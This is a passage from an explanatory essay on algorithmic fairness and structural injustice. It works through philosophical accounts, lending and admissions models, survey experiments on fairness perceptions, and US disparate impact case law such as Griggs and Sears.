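| Why the drug helps less | Still informative without injustice? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant affects how the body processes it | Yes | Developing treatments that work for these patients |
| Type 2 diabetes, which unjust conditions made more common, weakens its effect | Yes, though fewer disadvantaged people would be diabetic | Preventing diabetes |
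| Patients with low incomes or unstable housing miss appointments or cannot store it properly | No | Transport, housing help and support from a case manager |

Refusing the drug to diabetic patients compounds an injustice, as Loi and colleagues accept, but the drug would not work for them. In the last case, the drug works normally in the patient's body, and the obstacle is practical.

Suppose a hospital has 100 doses of a drug that cures 80% of patients with secure housing and 50% of those without it. Giving every dose to securely housed patients cures 80 people, while dividing the doses equally between the groups cures 65. If transport and a place to store the drug raised the cure rate for patients without secure housing to 80%, the hospital could divide the doses equally and still cure 80, though it would have to pay for the support. No such help is available for the diabetic patients at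 the point of treatment.

Failing the test therefore counts against some uses of evidence and in favour of others. Evidence that fails points to an unjust obstacle that somebody might be able to remove. Sending extra patrols to search residents leaves the obstacle in place and puts another burden on the people it already holds back. Officials could use the same crime records to reduce the danger through better street lighting or mediation between neighbours. Loi and colleagues ask for more caution when failed evidence would lead to a burden or sanction, and treat the failure as an additional reason to offer support. Passing the test adds no restriction and favours neither use, so a blood alcohol reading can lead to a driving ban or to treatment for alcoholism.

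The distinction between burdens and support is less clear when the benefit is scarce, because giving a dose to one patient means another goes without. Loi and colleagues note that police patrols can also be a burden or a support, depending on whether officers behave like helpful neighbours or like an outside force.

The test also covers less than Hellman's principle. Aliyah's lack of skills would predict poor work even in a just society, although fewer people would lack them. An employer who rejects her therefore passes the test, as does the doctor who refuses to prescribe a drug that will not work. But skills can be taught, whereas the doctor cannot cure diabetes during a visit, so an employer may have a reason outside the test to offer training.

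### Whether anyone can know what a just world would be like

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued that we cannot change a person's race in a causal model and leave everything else as it was. Someone might raise the same objection to imagining American history without segregation. Loi and colleagues reply that many mechanisms do not depend on injustice, including the optics of a camera and the chemistry of a drug. They accept that imagining a just world involves uncertainty but think reasonable confidence is enough. In a just world, they think, eyewitnesses would almost certainly still see and report fleeing suspects, but a postcode would probably no longer predict whether someone repays a loan.

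The postcode example is less certain than they suggest, because the credit study found that people seem to learn some of their payment habits where they grow up. Postcodes might still predict repayment in a just society if those habits arose innocently, but might not if the habits resulted from an injustice. The study left open which is true.

Another difficulty is that predictive power comes in degrees. Suppose a district has five times the average rate of violent crime today and would have one and a half times the average without past injustice. Without that injustice, its crime records would still be informative, but less so. The records pass the fourth step because the connection would remain. Yet Loi and colleagues reject neighbourhood crime records because their value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. It would be better to ask how much of the evidence's value would remain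 without the injustice, and to use the evidence more cautiously the less would remain.

The answer also depends on which world we count as nearby. Today's poor districts might be very different if discriminatory lending had never happened, but if it only stopped today, their residents would still be poor tomorrow and the old records would still predict crime. Researchers can sometimes study a smaller change, such as a lottery that gave families the chance to leave poor neighbourhoods, but this does not show what a wholly just country would look like. The test works best where we understand the mechanism, as with missed appointments, and worst where the injustice is old and has affected almost everything.

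### Who may demand a correction

So far the bank's critics have had to show that their principle is right. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) argues that they must also show that nobody could reasonably reject their demands. Calling a model biased, in a law or a campaign for example, amounts to demanding that somebody change it. According to the paper, people who use power or pressure to make demands that others could reasonably reject are imposing their will, much as they would by ordering everyone to observe the Sabbath. Disagreement is reasonable only if it would remain even if both sides reasoned flawlessly and had equally good evidence, so rejecting a well-supported fact isn't reasonable.

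On this view, common accounts of bias make two assumptions they can't justify. One is that inequality is bad in itself, which many theories of justice deny. The other is that any action that adds to an unjust situation is wrong. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* illustrates the first problem with screening for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. Human graders detect 90% of serious cases, while a model detects 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. An egalitarian has to find something wrong with the new gap. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough can welcome the model, because both groups get better care.

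The article adds that members of M attend screening less often, partly because job discrimination has left them in insecure work and they cannot afford the time off. At first they make up 7.3% of the patients whom graders refer to specialists. Of every 1,000 such patients, 73 belong to M and 927 do not. With the model, these numbers rise to

$$73 \times \frac{97}{90} \approx 79 \quad \text{and} \quad 927 \times \frac{100}{90} = 1{,}030,$$

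so M's share falls to 7.1% even though more of its members get help. The model has widened an unjust gap, but a clinic that uses it has not obviously done wrong. If the model found only 89% of cases in M, almost any theory would object, because doctors would be giving those patients less than the accepted standard of care.

The singer Taylor Swift is a test case for the second assumption. Her looks and race may have helped her career in an unjust society, and each ticket she sells widens the resulting inequality. Perhaps the state should tax her more, but it is hard to believe that she should stop selling tickets. The example fits Young's account, in which ordinary, permissible actions can add up to an injustice. It is weaker as an objection to Hellman, because the insurer treats Amy's abuse as a reason for raising her premium, while Swift does not treat anyone's disadvantage as a reason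 for selling a ticket.

The article proposes that we call a model biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are neglecting their responsibilities. The first condition settles the bank's case too easily. The bank's model is accurate, so it cannot be biased under this proposal, however unjust the borrowers' poverty is and however little they could reasonably accept it.

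The requirement also puts the burden of proof only on those who complain. Refusing a mortgage affects a family's life at least as much as a complaint affects a bank, yet the bank does not have to show that its lending rule is beyond reasonable objection. Even the most permissive theories may require more than they seem to. The article points out that libertarians object to wealth that comes from slavery or from laws that kept Black Americans out of markets. They could therefore object to some of the inequality that American lenders reproduce.

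The argument is a reason for regulators and campaigners to look for corrections that people with different views of justice can accept. It does not limit what a bank may do by choice because, according to the article, a chief executive who decides her own company's model is too biased to use imposes nothing on anyone.

### Measuring departures from a theory of justice

If people disagree about justice, it should at least be clear which theory a fairness measure is based on. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) propose an approach they call *approximate justice*. One first chooses a theory of what each individual should get and measures how far the actual results depart from it. Since no real system is perfect, one then checks whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups.

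It is necessary to check both whether individuals get the right decision and whether groups are treated differently. Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but a prejudiced teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group. Most students get the right grade, so the class as a whole looks close to just, and only comparing the groups reveals the pattern. A bank that tosses a coin for each loan will approve about half of every group, so there is no group pattern, but the bank will refuse many people who would have repaid.

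The choice of theory changes what the second check compares. Let $U$ be the benefit a person receives. An egalitarian compares the groups' average benefits, while someone who thinks that everybody should have enough compares the shares who reach some threshold $t$:

$$E(U \mid a) = E(U \mid b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(U > t \mid a) = P(U > t \mid b)$$

If patients need a whole pill to recover, half a pill is no better than none, so the second formula is right. In the eye clinic, someone who thinks a 90% detection rate is enough would say that neither group's care falls short, while an egalitarian would find a gap of three percentage points.

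A third theory judges a distribution by how well off its worst-off members are. Suppose six people, three in group A and three in group B, earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. The lowest wage is always €10, so by this theory alone it makes no difference who gets which wage. But if the three lowest wages go to group B, its average is €20 and group A's is €50. If the wages alternate, starting with A, the averages are €30 for A and €40 for B. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi assume that the groups have similar talents and motivation, and regard the first pattern as a sign of unequal opportunities. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues take up the idea in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, but build their group comparison from pairs or small sets of people, so that an applicant rejected by a bank can point to someone similar whom it approved.

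Hertweck, Heitz and Loi use "structural injustice" more narrowly than Young did, to mean patterns in a decision system's own data. Their method therefore cannot determine whether the bank should consider why its applicants are poor. If the bank decides that people deserve loans according to their real chance of repaying, a perfectly accurate model produces no departures from justice, and the discrimination that lowered applicants' incomes is not considered. If the bank decides that this discrimination should not count against them, the same approvals depart from justice, and the departures mostly affect one group.

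## Adjusting the model or changing the conditions behind the data

Suppose a bank accepts that low wages and high rents explain why one group repays its loans less often. It could approve more applications from that group, but wages and rents would stay the same, and some of the new borrowers would fall behind for the same reasons. A structural explanation can therefore be a reason to adjust the model, or to leave it alone and change conditions such as wages and rents.

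Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, take structural injustice as a reason to adjust the model. They call a use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, even if every prediction is correct. They endorse a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to set a higher risk threshold for Black suspects than for white ones, because harsh treatment by the courts does more damage to Black communities. Suppose, with invented figures, that detaining someone who would otherwise reoffend prevents 100 units of harm. Each detention causes 30 units of harm in one community and 40 in another, where many families have already lost a parent or a wage to prison. Detention then prevents more harm than it causes only when the risk of reoffending is above 30% in the first community and 40% in the second, so a single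 cut-off of 30% would detain too many people in the second.

### A fair loan that does not help

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2022) gives a contrasting example in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*. A technology company drives up housing costs in a growing city. Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two, faces eviction because her landlord wants to renovate and charge more, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. Under public pressure, the company offers residents low-interest loans through a model that satisfies equality of opportunity, a fairness measure. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But her rent problem remains, so she will probably build up debts and end up worse off.

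Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness measures concern how a model distributes things such as loans or accurate predictions. Mandy's trouble comes from the process that raised the rents. That process is structural injustice in Young's sense, and no distribution of loans changes it. Whether a fair distribution matters morally therefore depends on the conditions around it. Kasirzadeh would still keep the measures, and treats distributive and structural justice as complements.

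Kasirzadeh's example makes her case look easier than it is. A loan is a poor remedy for someone who cannot repay it, whatever caused their poverty. Equality of opportunity does not require such a loan, since it equalises approvals only among people who would repay. A different applicant might use a loan to buy a flat and escape the rising rents. The company also helped to cause the problem more directly than most lenders did. But Kasirzadeh is right that a measure calculated from a lender's own decisions cannot show whether its borrowers' circumstances are improving, since the company could meet its target every year while evictions continued.

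### Lowering the stakes

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that conflicts between fairness measures are so troubling because of two conditions outside the model. Injustice gives one group more of the attribute that counts against people, and the decision then punishes people for having it. His *relational response* is to reduce the difference between the groups before anyone makes a decision. His *structural response* is to reduce the harm that follows from an unfavourable one. The earlier formula for what a choice costs can represent both:

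$$\text{average gap in harm} = (p_A - p_B) \times c$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of groups A and B that the model labels high-risk, and $c$ is the harm the label does to each person who receives it. The relational response reduces the difference in brackets, and the structural response reduces $c$.

Green's main application is the decision to hold defendants in jail until trial, which many American courts make with the help of risk scores. Detention makes conviction more likely and later employment less likely. Suppose 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants are high-risk, and a court detains every high-risk defendant for 60 days. Black defendants would then spend an average of six more days in jail than white defendants, and a perfectly accurate score would preserve that gap. Under the relational response, governments would spend more on education, welfare and affordable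 housing, which Green cites as ways to reduce crime, and repeal laws that criminalized conduct in order to subjugate minorities. Under the structural response, courts would detain fewer people or offer high-risk defendants support. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and, according to Green, saw no increase in reoffending. If the average stay in the example fell to 20 days, the gap would fall to two days, even though the defendants and their scores had not changed.

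Green would keep ordinary fairness measures for cases in which neither condition holds. He also sees other uses for algorithms, such as clearing old criminal records, which several states already do. But "escape" is too strong a word for his proposal, because a court that detains anyone still has to decide which errors to equalise as long as the groups' risks differ, though the choice matters less when mistakes do less harm.

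Loans and college places are harder, because people want them and there may not be enough for everyone. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) suggest creating more routes to the same opportunities. They build on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow place people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck becomes more severe when several institutions use the same model, because they all reject the same people.

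The bank in the first table of fair lending refused 24% of group A and 38% of group B. If five banks use its model, those shares of each group cannot borrow from any of them. If the five banks had the same refusal rates but judged people independently, the shares refused by all five would be

$$0.24^5 \approx 0.08\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.38^5 \approx 0.8\%.$$

The share of people who cannot borrow from any bank would differ between the groups by less than one percentage point, down from 14, even though no bank had changed its refusal rates. Real banks look at similar records, so their refusals would overlap and the benefit would be smaller.

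### What a bank or college owes

Banks and colleges did not design the housing market or the school system, and they might say that repairing them is someone else's job. The usual way of assigning responsibility supports this reply, because it holds people liable for what they controlled and knew they were doing. Young thought liability suited individual wrongs but not structural injustice, where nobody can trace the result to one person's action.

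She added a *social connection model*, in which everyone whose actions help to keep an unjust structure going shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns what to do next, not whom to blame, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. According to Kasirzadeh, Young listed four things to consider in deciding what a particular person or institution should do:

- **Power:** how much it can influence the structure
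- **Privilege:** how much it benefits from the structure
- **Interest:** what it stands to gain from change, which is most for the victims
- **Collective ability:** whether it belongs to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a church

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply the model to medical algorithms. They assign responsibility to company heads, engineers, governments and ordinary citizens, with different tasks for each. In one of their examples, poor and non-white patients report knee pain more often than doctors' readings of their X-rays would predict. Emma Pierson and her colleagues trained a model on patients' own reports of pain instead of doctors' gradings, and it explained much more of the difference. Engineers can make this kind of change themselves, but they need X-rays from a wide range of patients, which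 hospitals and funders have to collect. Engineers also do not decide research budgets. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people.

Young meant her model to supplement liability, so a bank that once refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods is still liable for that, and the bank in Binns's example has to correct the records its lenient clerks distorted. For rents and wages, a bank has only a shared responsibility, which grows with its influence and its earnings from high house prices. It could support building cheaper homes and press other lenders to do the same. A college could campaign for fairer school funding, but it could not equalise school budgets alone.

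This answer doesn't say how much a bank must do. A bank that funds one housing project and a bank that changes all its lending terms could both claim to have done their share. Lin and Chen cite critics who find the shared responsibility too vague, and others, including Martha Nussbaum, who object to separating it from blame. The objection about blame seems right for a bank that has ignored its responsibility for ten years, and Kasirzadeh accepts that we sometimes rightly blame people who fail to take their responsibility seriously. A bank's duties are clearest for conditions it sets itself, such as what happens to a customer who pays late.

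### What a late payment costs over time

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model how such a penalty affects two groups over repeated rounds of lending. Each person has a chance $\pi$ of paying on time, and the bank lends to everyone whose chance is above a cut-off. A borrower who pays on time gains $k$, so the next payment becomes more likely. One who pays late loses $c \times k$, where $c$ is the severity of the penalty. People whom the bank refuses stay as they were. A borrower's expected change is

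$$k\pi - ck(1-\pi),$$

which is positive only if $\pi$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. If $k$ is five percentage points, the results for two borrowers are:

| Chance of paying on time | Severe penalty ($c = 3$) | Milder penalty ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +1 point | +3 points |
| 60% | −3 points | +1 point |

On average, a loan harms the second borrower under the severe penalty but helps her under the milder one.

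Suppose that, for any given chance of repayment, the share of people above it is at least as large in the advantaged group as in the other. Zhang and Hosoi prove that if the bank has one cut-off for everyone, and nobody's chance reaches 0 or 100%, the advantaged group's average changes at least as favourably as the other's, so the gap never narrows. They state this for every cut-off, but it is guaranteed only for cut-offs at or above the break-even point. For example, let $c$ be 1 and the cut-off 30%, and suppose everyone in the advantaged group has a 40% chance and everyone else 10%. Only the advantaged group borrows, its members lose on average, and the gap shrinks. A cut-off below the break-even point can narrow the gap only through loans that tend to harm the borrower. Over many rounds, people end up either certain to repay or stuck below the cut-off.

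Zhang and Hosoi compare moving the cut-offs with reducing the penalty, either for everyone or, with the same resources, by twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. In simulations of 20 rounds, policymakers who cared most about equality often did best by moving the cut-offs, because this could make the advantaged group worse off. Those who cared more about the overall gain were more likely to do best by reducing the penalty for only the disadvantaged group, probably because this turned more of its members' loans from harmful to helpful.

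They also estimated risks for Black and white people who applied for mortgages in Massachusetts in 2021. When $c$ was below 1, both groups eventually became certain to repay, and the choice of intervention made little difference. When $c$ was above 1 and the policymaker could reduce it a lot, reducing it for everyone worked best. The estimates use only four features, and in the model nobody recovers without a loan, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast what would happen in Massachusetts. Lenders and governments can reduce real penalties, for example by limiting how much one late payment lowers a credit score or by letting borrowers pause payments in a crisis.

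### A quota that ignores where people live

Adjusting decisions by group can also miss people outside the group who face the same conditions. Tang and colleagues prove this for a college with applicants from a rich and a poor region. Minority applicants are more likely than majority applicants to come from the poor region, and the college reserves a larger share of places for them than their share of all applicants. In some cases, majority applicants from the poor region then need higher scores than minority applicants from the rich one.

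Suppose 500 minority and 1,500 majority applicants compete for 400 places, and the college reserves 160 for the minority. It admits 32% of minority applicants and 16% of majority applicants, and applies those percentages in both regions. Scores follow a bell curve in each region, with a standard deviation of 200 and an average of 1000 in the poor region. The scores needed are:

| Applicants | Rich region averages 1200 | Rich region averages 1050 |
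|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 1094 | 1094 |
| Minority, rich region | 1294 | 1144 |
| Majority, poor region | 1199 | 1199 |
| Majority, rich region | 1399 | 1249 |

When the regions' averages are 200 points apart, majority applicants from the poor region need 95 fewer points than minority applicants from the rich region. At a 50-point gap, they need 55 more. The order reverses at a gap of about 105 points. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the quota becomes more likely to create a new disadvantage as the old one shrinks. As the rich region's average falls, minority applicants there need a lower score, while the score majority applicants from the poor region need does not change.

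The paradox depends on an assumption that the proof uses but the theorem does not list, that the college admits the same share of a group from each region. A college with a quota might more naturally set one cut-off for each group. Majority applicants would then face the higher cut-off whatever the gap between regions. If 300 of the minority applicants and 500 of the majority applicants live in the poor region, the cut-offs differ by about 170 points when the regions are 200 points apart and by about 120 when they are 50 apart. Poor majority applicants are still harmed, but the harm no longer grows as conditions improve.

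Tang and colleagues state another important assumption, that group has no effect on preparation once region is fixed. Minority and majority applicants from the same region are then equally well prepared on average, so a majority applicant from the poor region has had a worse start than a minority applicant from the rich region and also faces a higher bar. That looks plainly unfair. If teachers in the rich region expected less of minority pupils, however, and this lowered their scores by 60 points on average, the bar for minority applicants there would drop from 1144 to 1084 in the second column. The difference between the bars would be larger, but part of it would make up for a real obstacle. Tang and colleagues want to rule out the idea that race itself shapes ability, and they acknowledge that their model omits discrimination within schools. A model could include that discrimination without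 assuming that race itself shapes ability.

If region is what matters, the college can adjust for it directly. Tang and colleagues also analyse plans that admit the same top share from every region. With the regions 200 points apart, a single cut-off for all applicants would give the poor region 49 of the 400 places. Admitting the top fifth of each region would give the poor region 160 places and raise the number of minority students from 77 to 100, without considering anyone's race.

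### Decisions that cannot wait

Someone who needs a loan this year cannot wait for structural reforms such as building cheaper homes. Better neighbourhoods would also come too late for most current applicants, because in the American housing lottery only children under 13 went on to earn more, and in the credit study hometowns had stopped affecting repayment by about age 25. For these applicants, changing the decision or its consequences may be the only useful remedy.

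The reply is weaker against reforms that reduce the harm of a bad result. A bank can cut its late fees, and a court can stop detaining people for minor charges, much faster than a government can repair a school system. Urgency also doesn't justify every adjustment. With the severe penalty in Zhang and Hosoi's model, a loan to someone with a 60% chance of paying on time does harm on average, however long reform takes.

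Changing a condition can make it safer to adjust the model. If the penalty for default falls from 3 to 1, a loan starts to help borrowers at a 50% chance of repayment instead of 75%. Lowering the cut-off without reducing the penalty would harm many of the new borrowers. If only the penalty fell, people with a 50% to 75% chance of repaying would still be refused loans that could now help them. Doing both avoids these problems, although somebody still has to cover the bank's losses.

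The two approaches can also compete for money and attention. Mandy's story suggests that a company may use a fair model to deflect demands for reform, but the story is invented, and finding out how often this happens would take data. Giving up an adjustment in the hope of reform is risky too, because a plausible reform may fail, as the monthly cash payments did in the experiment on late payments.

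An adjustment should also shrink as conditions improve. If the two regions in the college example became equal and the quota stayed at 160 places, majority applicants would still need about 105 more points than minority applicants. If only region affects preparation, as Tang and colleagues assume, those extra points would no longer correct any difference in preparation.

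## Which corrections the public and the courts accept

A college that gives extra points to one group of applicants has to defend the policy to rejected applicants, and sometimes to a judge. Binns thought the underlying dispute in such cases was about why the groups differ. If he was right, people who blame unjust structures should accept corrections that people who blame personal choices reject.

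Surveys do find this pattern, but they cannot show that the explanation came first. Someone who dislikes quotas for another reason may favour an explanation that makes quotas look unnecessary. To test whether explanations change people's views, researchers have to vary the explanation people are given and measure the effect.

### How Americans explain racial gaps

Respondents to the General Social Survey, a regular study of American opinion, have long answered a question (*racdif4*) about whether Black Americans have worse jobs, income and housing because most of them "just don't have the motivation or willpower" to get out of poverty. That explanation is close to personal choice, although blaming people's character is not quite the same as saying they chose the result.

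| Year | Yes | No | Share who say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 836 | 434 | 66% |
| 1996 | 926 | 902 | 51% |
| 2016 | 786 | 1,035 | 43% |
| 2018 | 566 | 927 | 38% |
| 2021 | 706 | 1,960 | 26% |
| 2024 | 305 | 721 | 30% |

These shares come from unweighted counts and leave out people who gave no opinion. The steep drop after 2018 came when the survey moved largely online, and people may answer more carefully, or more honestly, without an interviewer. But the decline over nearly fifty years is too large and steady to be only an effect of the method.

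The share of people who blame willpower can fall without more people blaming structure, because the survey asks about discrimination, schooling and inborn ability separately, and a person can accept several explanations or none. PBS's *Americans' views on racial discrimination have shifted substantially in 4 years* (2025) reports that in 2021, 60% of Americans thought Black people faced high levels of discrimination. NewsOne's *Poll Finds Many Believe Black People Face Discrimination* reports that the figure had fallen to 45% by the 2025 poll. The willpower explanation stayed far below its earlier level over the same period.

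The causes people see behind racial gaps strongly predict whether they support redistribution and programmes aimed at Black Americans. White Democrats and Black Americans are much more likely than white Republicans to attribute the gaps to past and present circumstances, and they are also more willing to support these policies. But the same division already exists among teenagers and follows their parents' politics. Families may pass on the explanation and the policy preference together, in which case neither has to cause the other.

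### Whether people mind features that nobody chose

If people think like luck egalitarians, they should object when a model uses facts that a person could not control. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about this in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They described the use of COMPAS in bail decisions and asked whether it was fair to use each of ten features. Respondents also rated each feature from 1 to 7 on eight properties, including its relevance and whether a person could change it by choice.

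Among the 196 respondents from an online work platform, 94% thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history, but only 26% thought it fair to use that of friends and relatives. This gap seems to reflect how much control defendants have over each factor, but control doesn't easily explain why only 21% accepted the use of education and behaviour at school, which people can influence at least a little.

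Relevance turned out to matter much more than control. Each extra point for control multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 1.18, and each extra point for relevance multiplied them by 2.47. Over the six steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, that comes to

$$1.18^6 \approx 2.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.47^6 \approx 227.$$

Respondents also rated whether a feature could result from belonging to a legally protected group. Of the properties in the survey, this was the closest to a structural explanation, and it made no detectable difference once the others were held fixed.

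These findings are correlational, since Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not try to change anyone's beliefs. A person who already thinks a feature is unfair may call it irrelevant for that reason. Still, a single formula predicted about 88% of people's fairness judgments from their ratings of the features, so respondents seem to have disagreed more about the facts than about how to weigh them. They disagreed most about causes, which makes it less likely that stakeholders will agree on the acceptable paths in a causal model.

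*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the survey with 2,157 people and six kinds of decision, including loans, insurance and unemployment aid. Formulas fitted to one kind of decision predicted verdicts on the others with roughly 80% accuracy. In another version, respondents rated whether a feature made decisions more accurate instead of rating its relevance. With some exceptions, this rating predicted their verdicts better than any combination of the other seven. Most people seem to care more about whether a feature improves the prediction than about whether the person chose it.

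Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed 329 people about bail and found that left-leaning respondents generally rated the use of features as less fair than right-leaning ones did, though both sides ranked the features in much the same order. Conservatives are more likely to blame individuals for poverty and crime, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because one would then expect liberals to object mainly to features that reflect circumstances, and they were more critical across the board.

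### Experiments that change the explanation

*Opting Out or Denying Discrimination?* (Stephens and Levine, 2011) examines the explanation that women leave work by choice. The researchers first surveyed 117 stay-at-home mothers, most of them highly educated professionals. On average, the mothers agreed strongly that leaving had been their choice. Those who agreed most felt more in control of their lives but were less likely to blame workplace barriers or discrimination for the shortage of women in senior jobs. This too is only a correlation. Mothers who had met fewer barriers may have had good reason to say they left by choice.

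In the experiment that followed, 46 students each sat for three minutes facing a poster for a talk about a book. The title was "Choosing to Leave" for some students and "Women at Home" for the others. They then rated statements such as "Men and women are equal in American society" on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who saw the word "choosing" gave statements implying that discrimination had ended an average rating of 3.9, and the others gave them 3.6.

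Stephens and Levine report this difference as statistically significant, but the result is fragile. If the two groups were the same size, the raw difference is smaller than its own standard error:

$$\frac{3.9 - 3.6}{\sqrt{1.2^2/23 + 0.9^2/23}} \approx 0.96.$$

The result became significant after an adjustment for how strongly each student identified as a feminist. The students answered that question after seeing the poster, so the poster could also have affected the answers used in the adjustment. The experiment did not measure support for any policy. The closest question was whether it is fair that people who take time off for children get fewer opportunities, and the average answers were 3.3 and 2.9.

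In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about corrections in two experiments with 1,193 Americans. Participants read about a model that advised employers on interviews or courts on bail. Some read that the model favoured members of historically disadvantaged groups over others with similar records, some that it favoured privileged groups, and some that it treated everyone alike. The rest were not told whom it favoured. Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups.

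Reading about structural injustice made no significant difference to how participants rated any of the models, but their politics and race did. For hiring, liberals rated the model that favoured disadvantaged groups about as highly as the one that treated everyone alike, while conservatives thought favouring disadvantaged groups was as unfair as favouring privileged ones. For bail, white participants' ratings differed from everyone else's. Participants across these groups approved of the model that treated everyone alike.

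Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different views about who is disadvantaged. Liberals did name more groups than conservatives, but so far the evidence only compares these two camps, and political differences could explain both the longer lists and the higher ratings.

The null result has limits. The study could detect a small-to-medium effect but could have missed a smaller one. In the hiring experiment, the participants who read about injustice joined a week after the rest, which weakens the comparison. The text also explained group differences by prejudice, describing companies that refused to hire people from certain groups. Readers might have reacted differently to the story of Larry and Lisa, which involves no such refusals. Experiments on racial inequality and government policy, rather than algorithms, have given more support to the idea that perceived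 causes matter. So an explanation can probably affect which corrections people accept, but a couple of paragraphs about past injustice are not enough to persuade someone who objects to group preferences.

### Rules that exclude more of one group

A court must decide a case even when the two sides disagree about the cause of a gap between groups. American employment law partly avoids this question by having courts consider the effects of a rule. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that is the same for everyone but excludes many more people from one group, without a good enough reason.

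The disparate impact doctrine began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into law in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the company began requiring a high-school diploma or passing scores on two tests for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not checked whether people with diplomas did the work better, and white employees hired before the rule did it well without them. The Court struck down the requirements without finding that the company had meant to discriminate.

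A claim now has three stages. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a substantial gap. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with *business necessity*. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller gap and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose an employer rejects everyone who has spent more than a year out of work, which excludes 25% of women and 5% of men. Women then pass at 79% of the men's rate (75/95), just below the 80% rule of thumb. If Lisa challenged this policy, the employer would have to show that a break makes people worse at the job, whether childcare prices forced her to stop working or she chose to. Even then, she might win by pointing to a short skills test that predicted performance equally well.

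The doctrine therefore requires very few assumptions about what causes a gap. The judges in *Griggs* mentioned segregated schools, a structural explanation, while Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds, where the gap between men and women is largely physical. The same test applies to both. The law does not require statistical parity, since an employer may keep a requirement that produces a gap if the job really needs it.

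### Corrections that count group membership

Employers may remove an unnecessary requirement, but the 1991 law forbids them to adjust scores on a job test, or set different cut-offs, because of race or sex. The 100-point credit in the earlier college example would be illegal on such a test, however unjust the schools had been. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Plans that admit the top students of every region are legally safer because they do not consider any applicant's race.

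The Court had set out much of its reasoning in *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond, Virginia, required its building contractors to pass at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned firms. About half of the residents were Black, yet minority-owned firms had received less than 1% of the city's main contracts. The Court held that discrimination in society at large could not justify the rule, and that the city needed strong evidence of discrimination in its own construction industry. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that there might be few Black contractors partly because Black people had chosen other careers.

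Under American constitutional law, an unjust cause is not enough by itself to justify a correction based on race. A government body must identify particular discrimination and prove it. Until it does, a court will treat personal choice as one of several possible explanations for a group difference. Structural injustice, as Young describes it, fails this test because it has no identifiable wrongdoer.

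### Whether women wanted to sell on commission

The best-known case about choice is *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accused the retailer of keeping women out of commission sales between 1973 and 1980. Commission staff sold expensive goods such as appliances and tyres, and earned much more than staff who sold clothes or cosmetics for an hourly wage. Women made up about 61% of applicants for full-time sales jobs at Sears but only 27% of its full-time commission hires.

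Sears replied that fewer women were interested. Suppose it had hired interested men and women at the same rate. To end up with 27% women, the share of female applicants who wanted commission work would have to be only

$$\frac{27/73}{61/39} \approx 0.24$$

times the share of male applicants who did. If 80% of the men wanted it, only 19% of the women could have. Differences in relevant experience could account for some of the gap, so the real difference in interest need not have been that extreme.

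The EEOC relied on statistics that adjusted for age, education and experience. It also pointed to Sears's guidance for managers, which described the ideal commission seller as vigorous and dominant, and to a personality test that asked applicants whether they had a low-pitched voice or had played football. The historian Alice Kessler-Harris testified that women had taken better-paid "men's" jobs whenever employers opened them. But the EEOC produced no woman who said Sears had turned her down for commission work because of her sex, which badly damaged its case.

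Sears managers testified that they had tried to persuade women to sell on commission and had often failed, because the women disliked the competition and the uncertain pay. Sears also had surveys of its staff and the general public, and a long-standing programme to promote women. Another historian, Rosalind Rosenberg, testified that women and men had different goals at work and that a gap did not prove discrimination.

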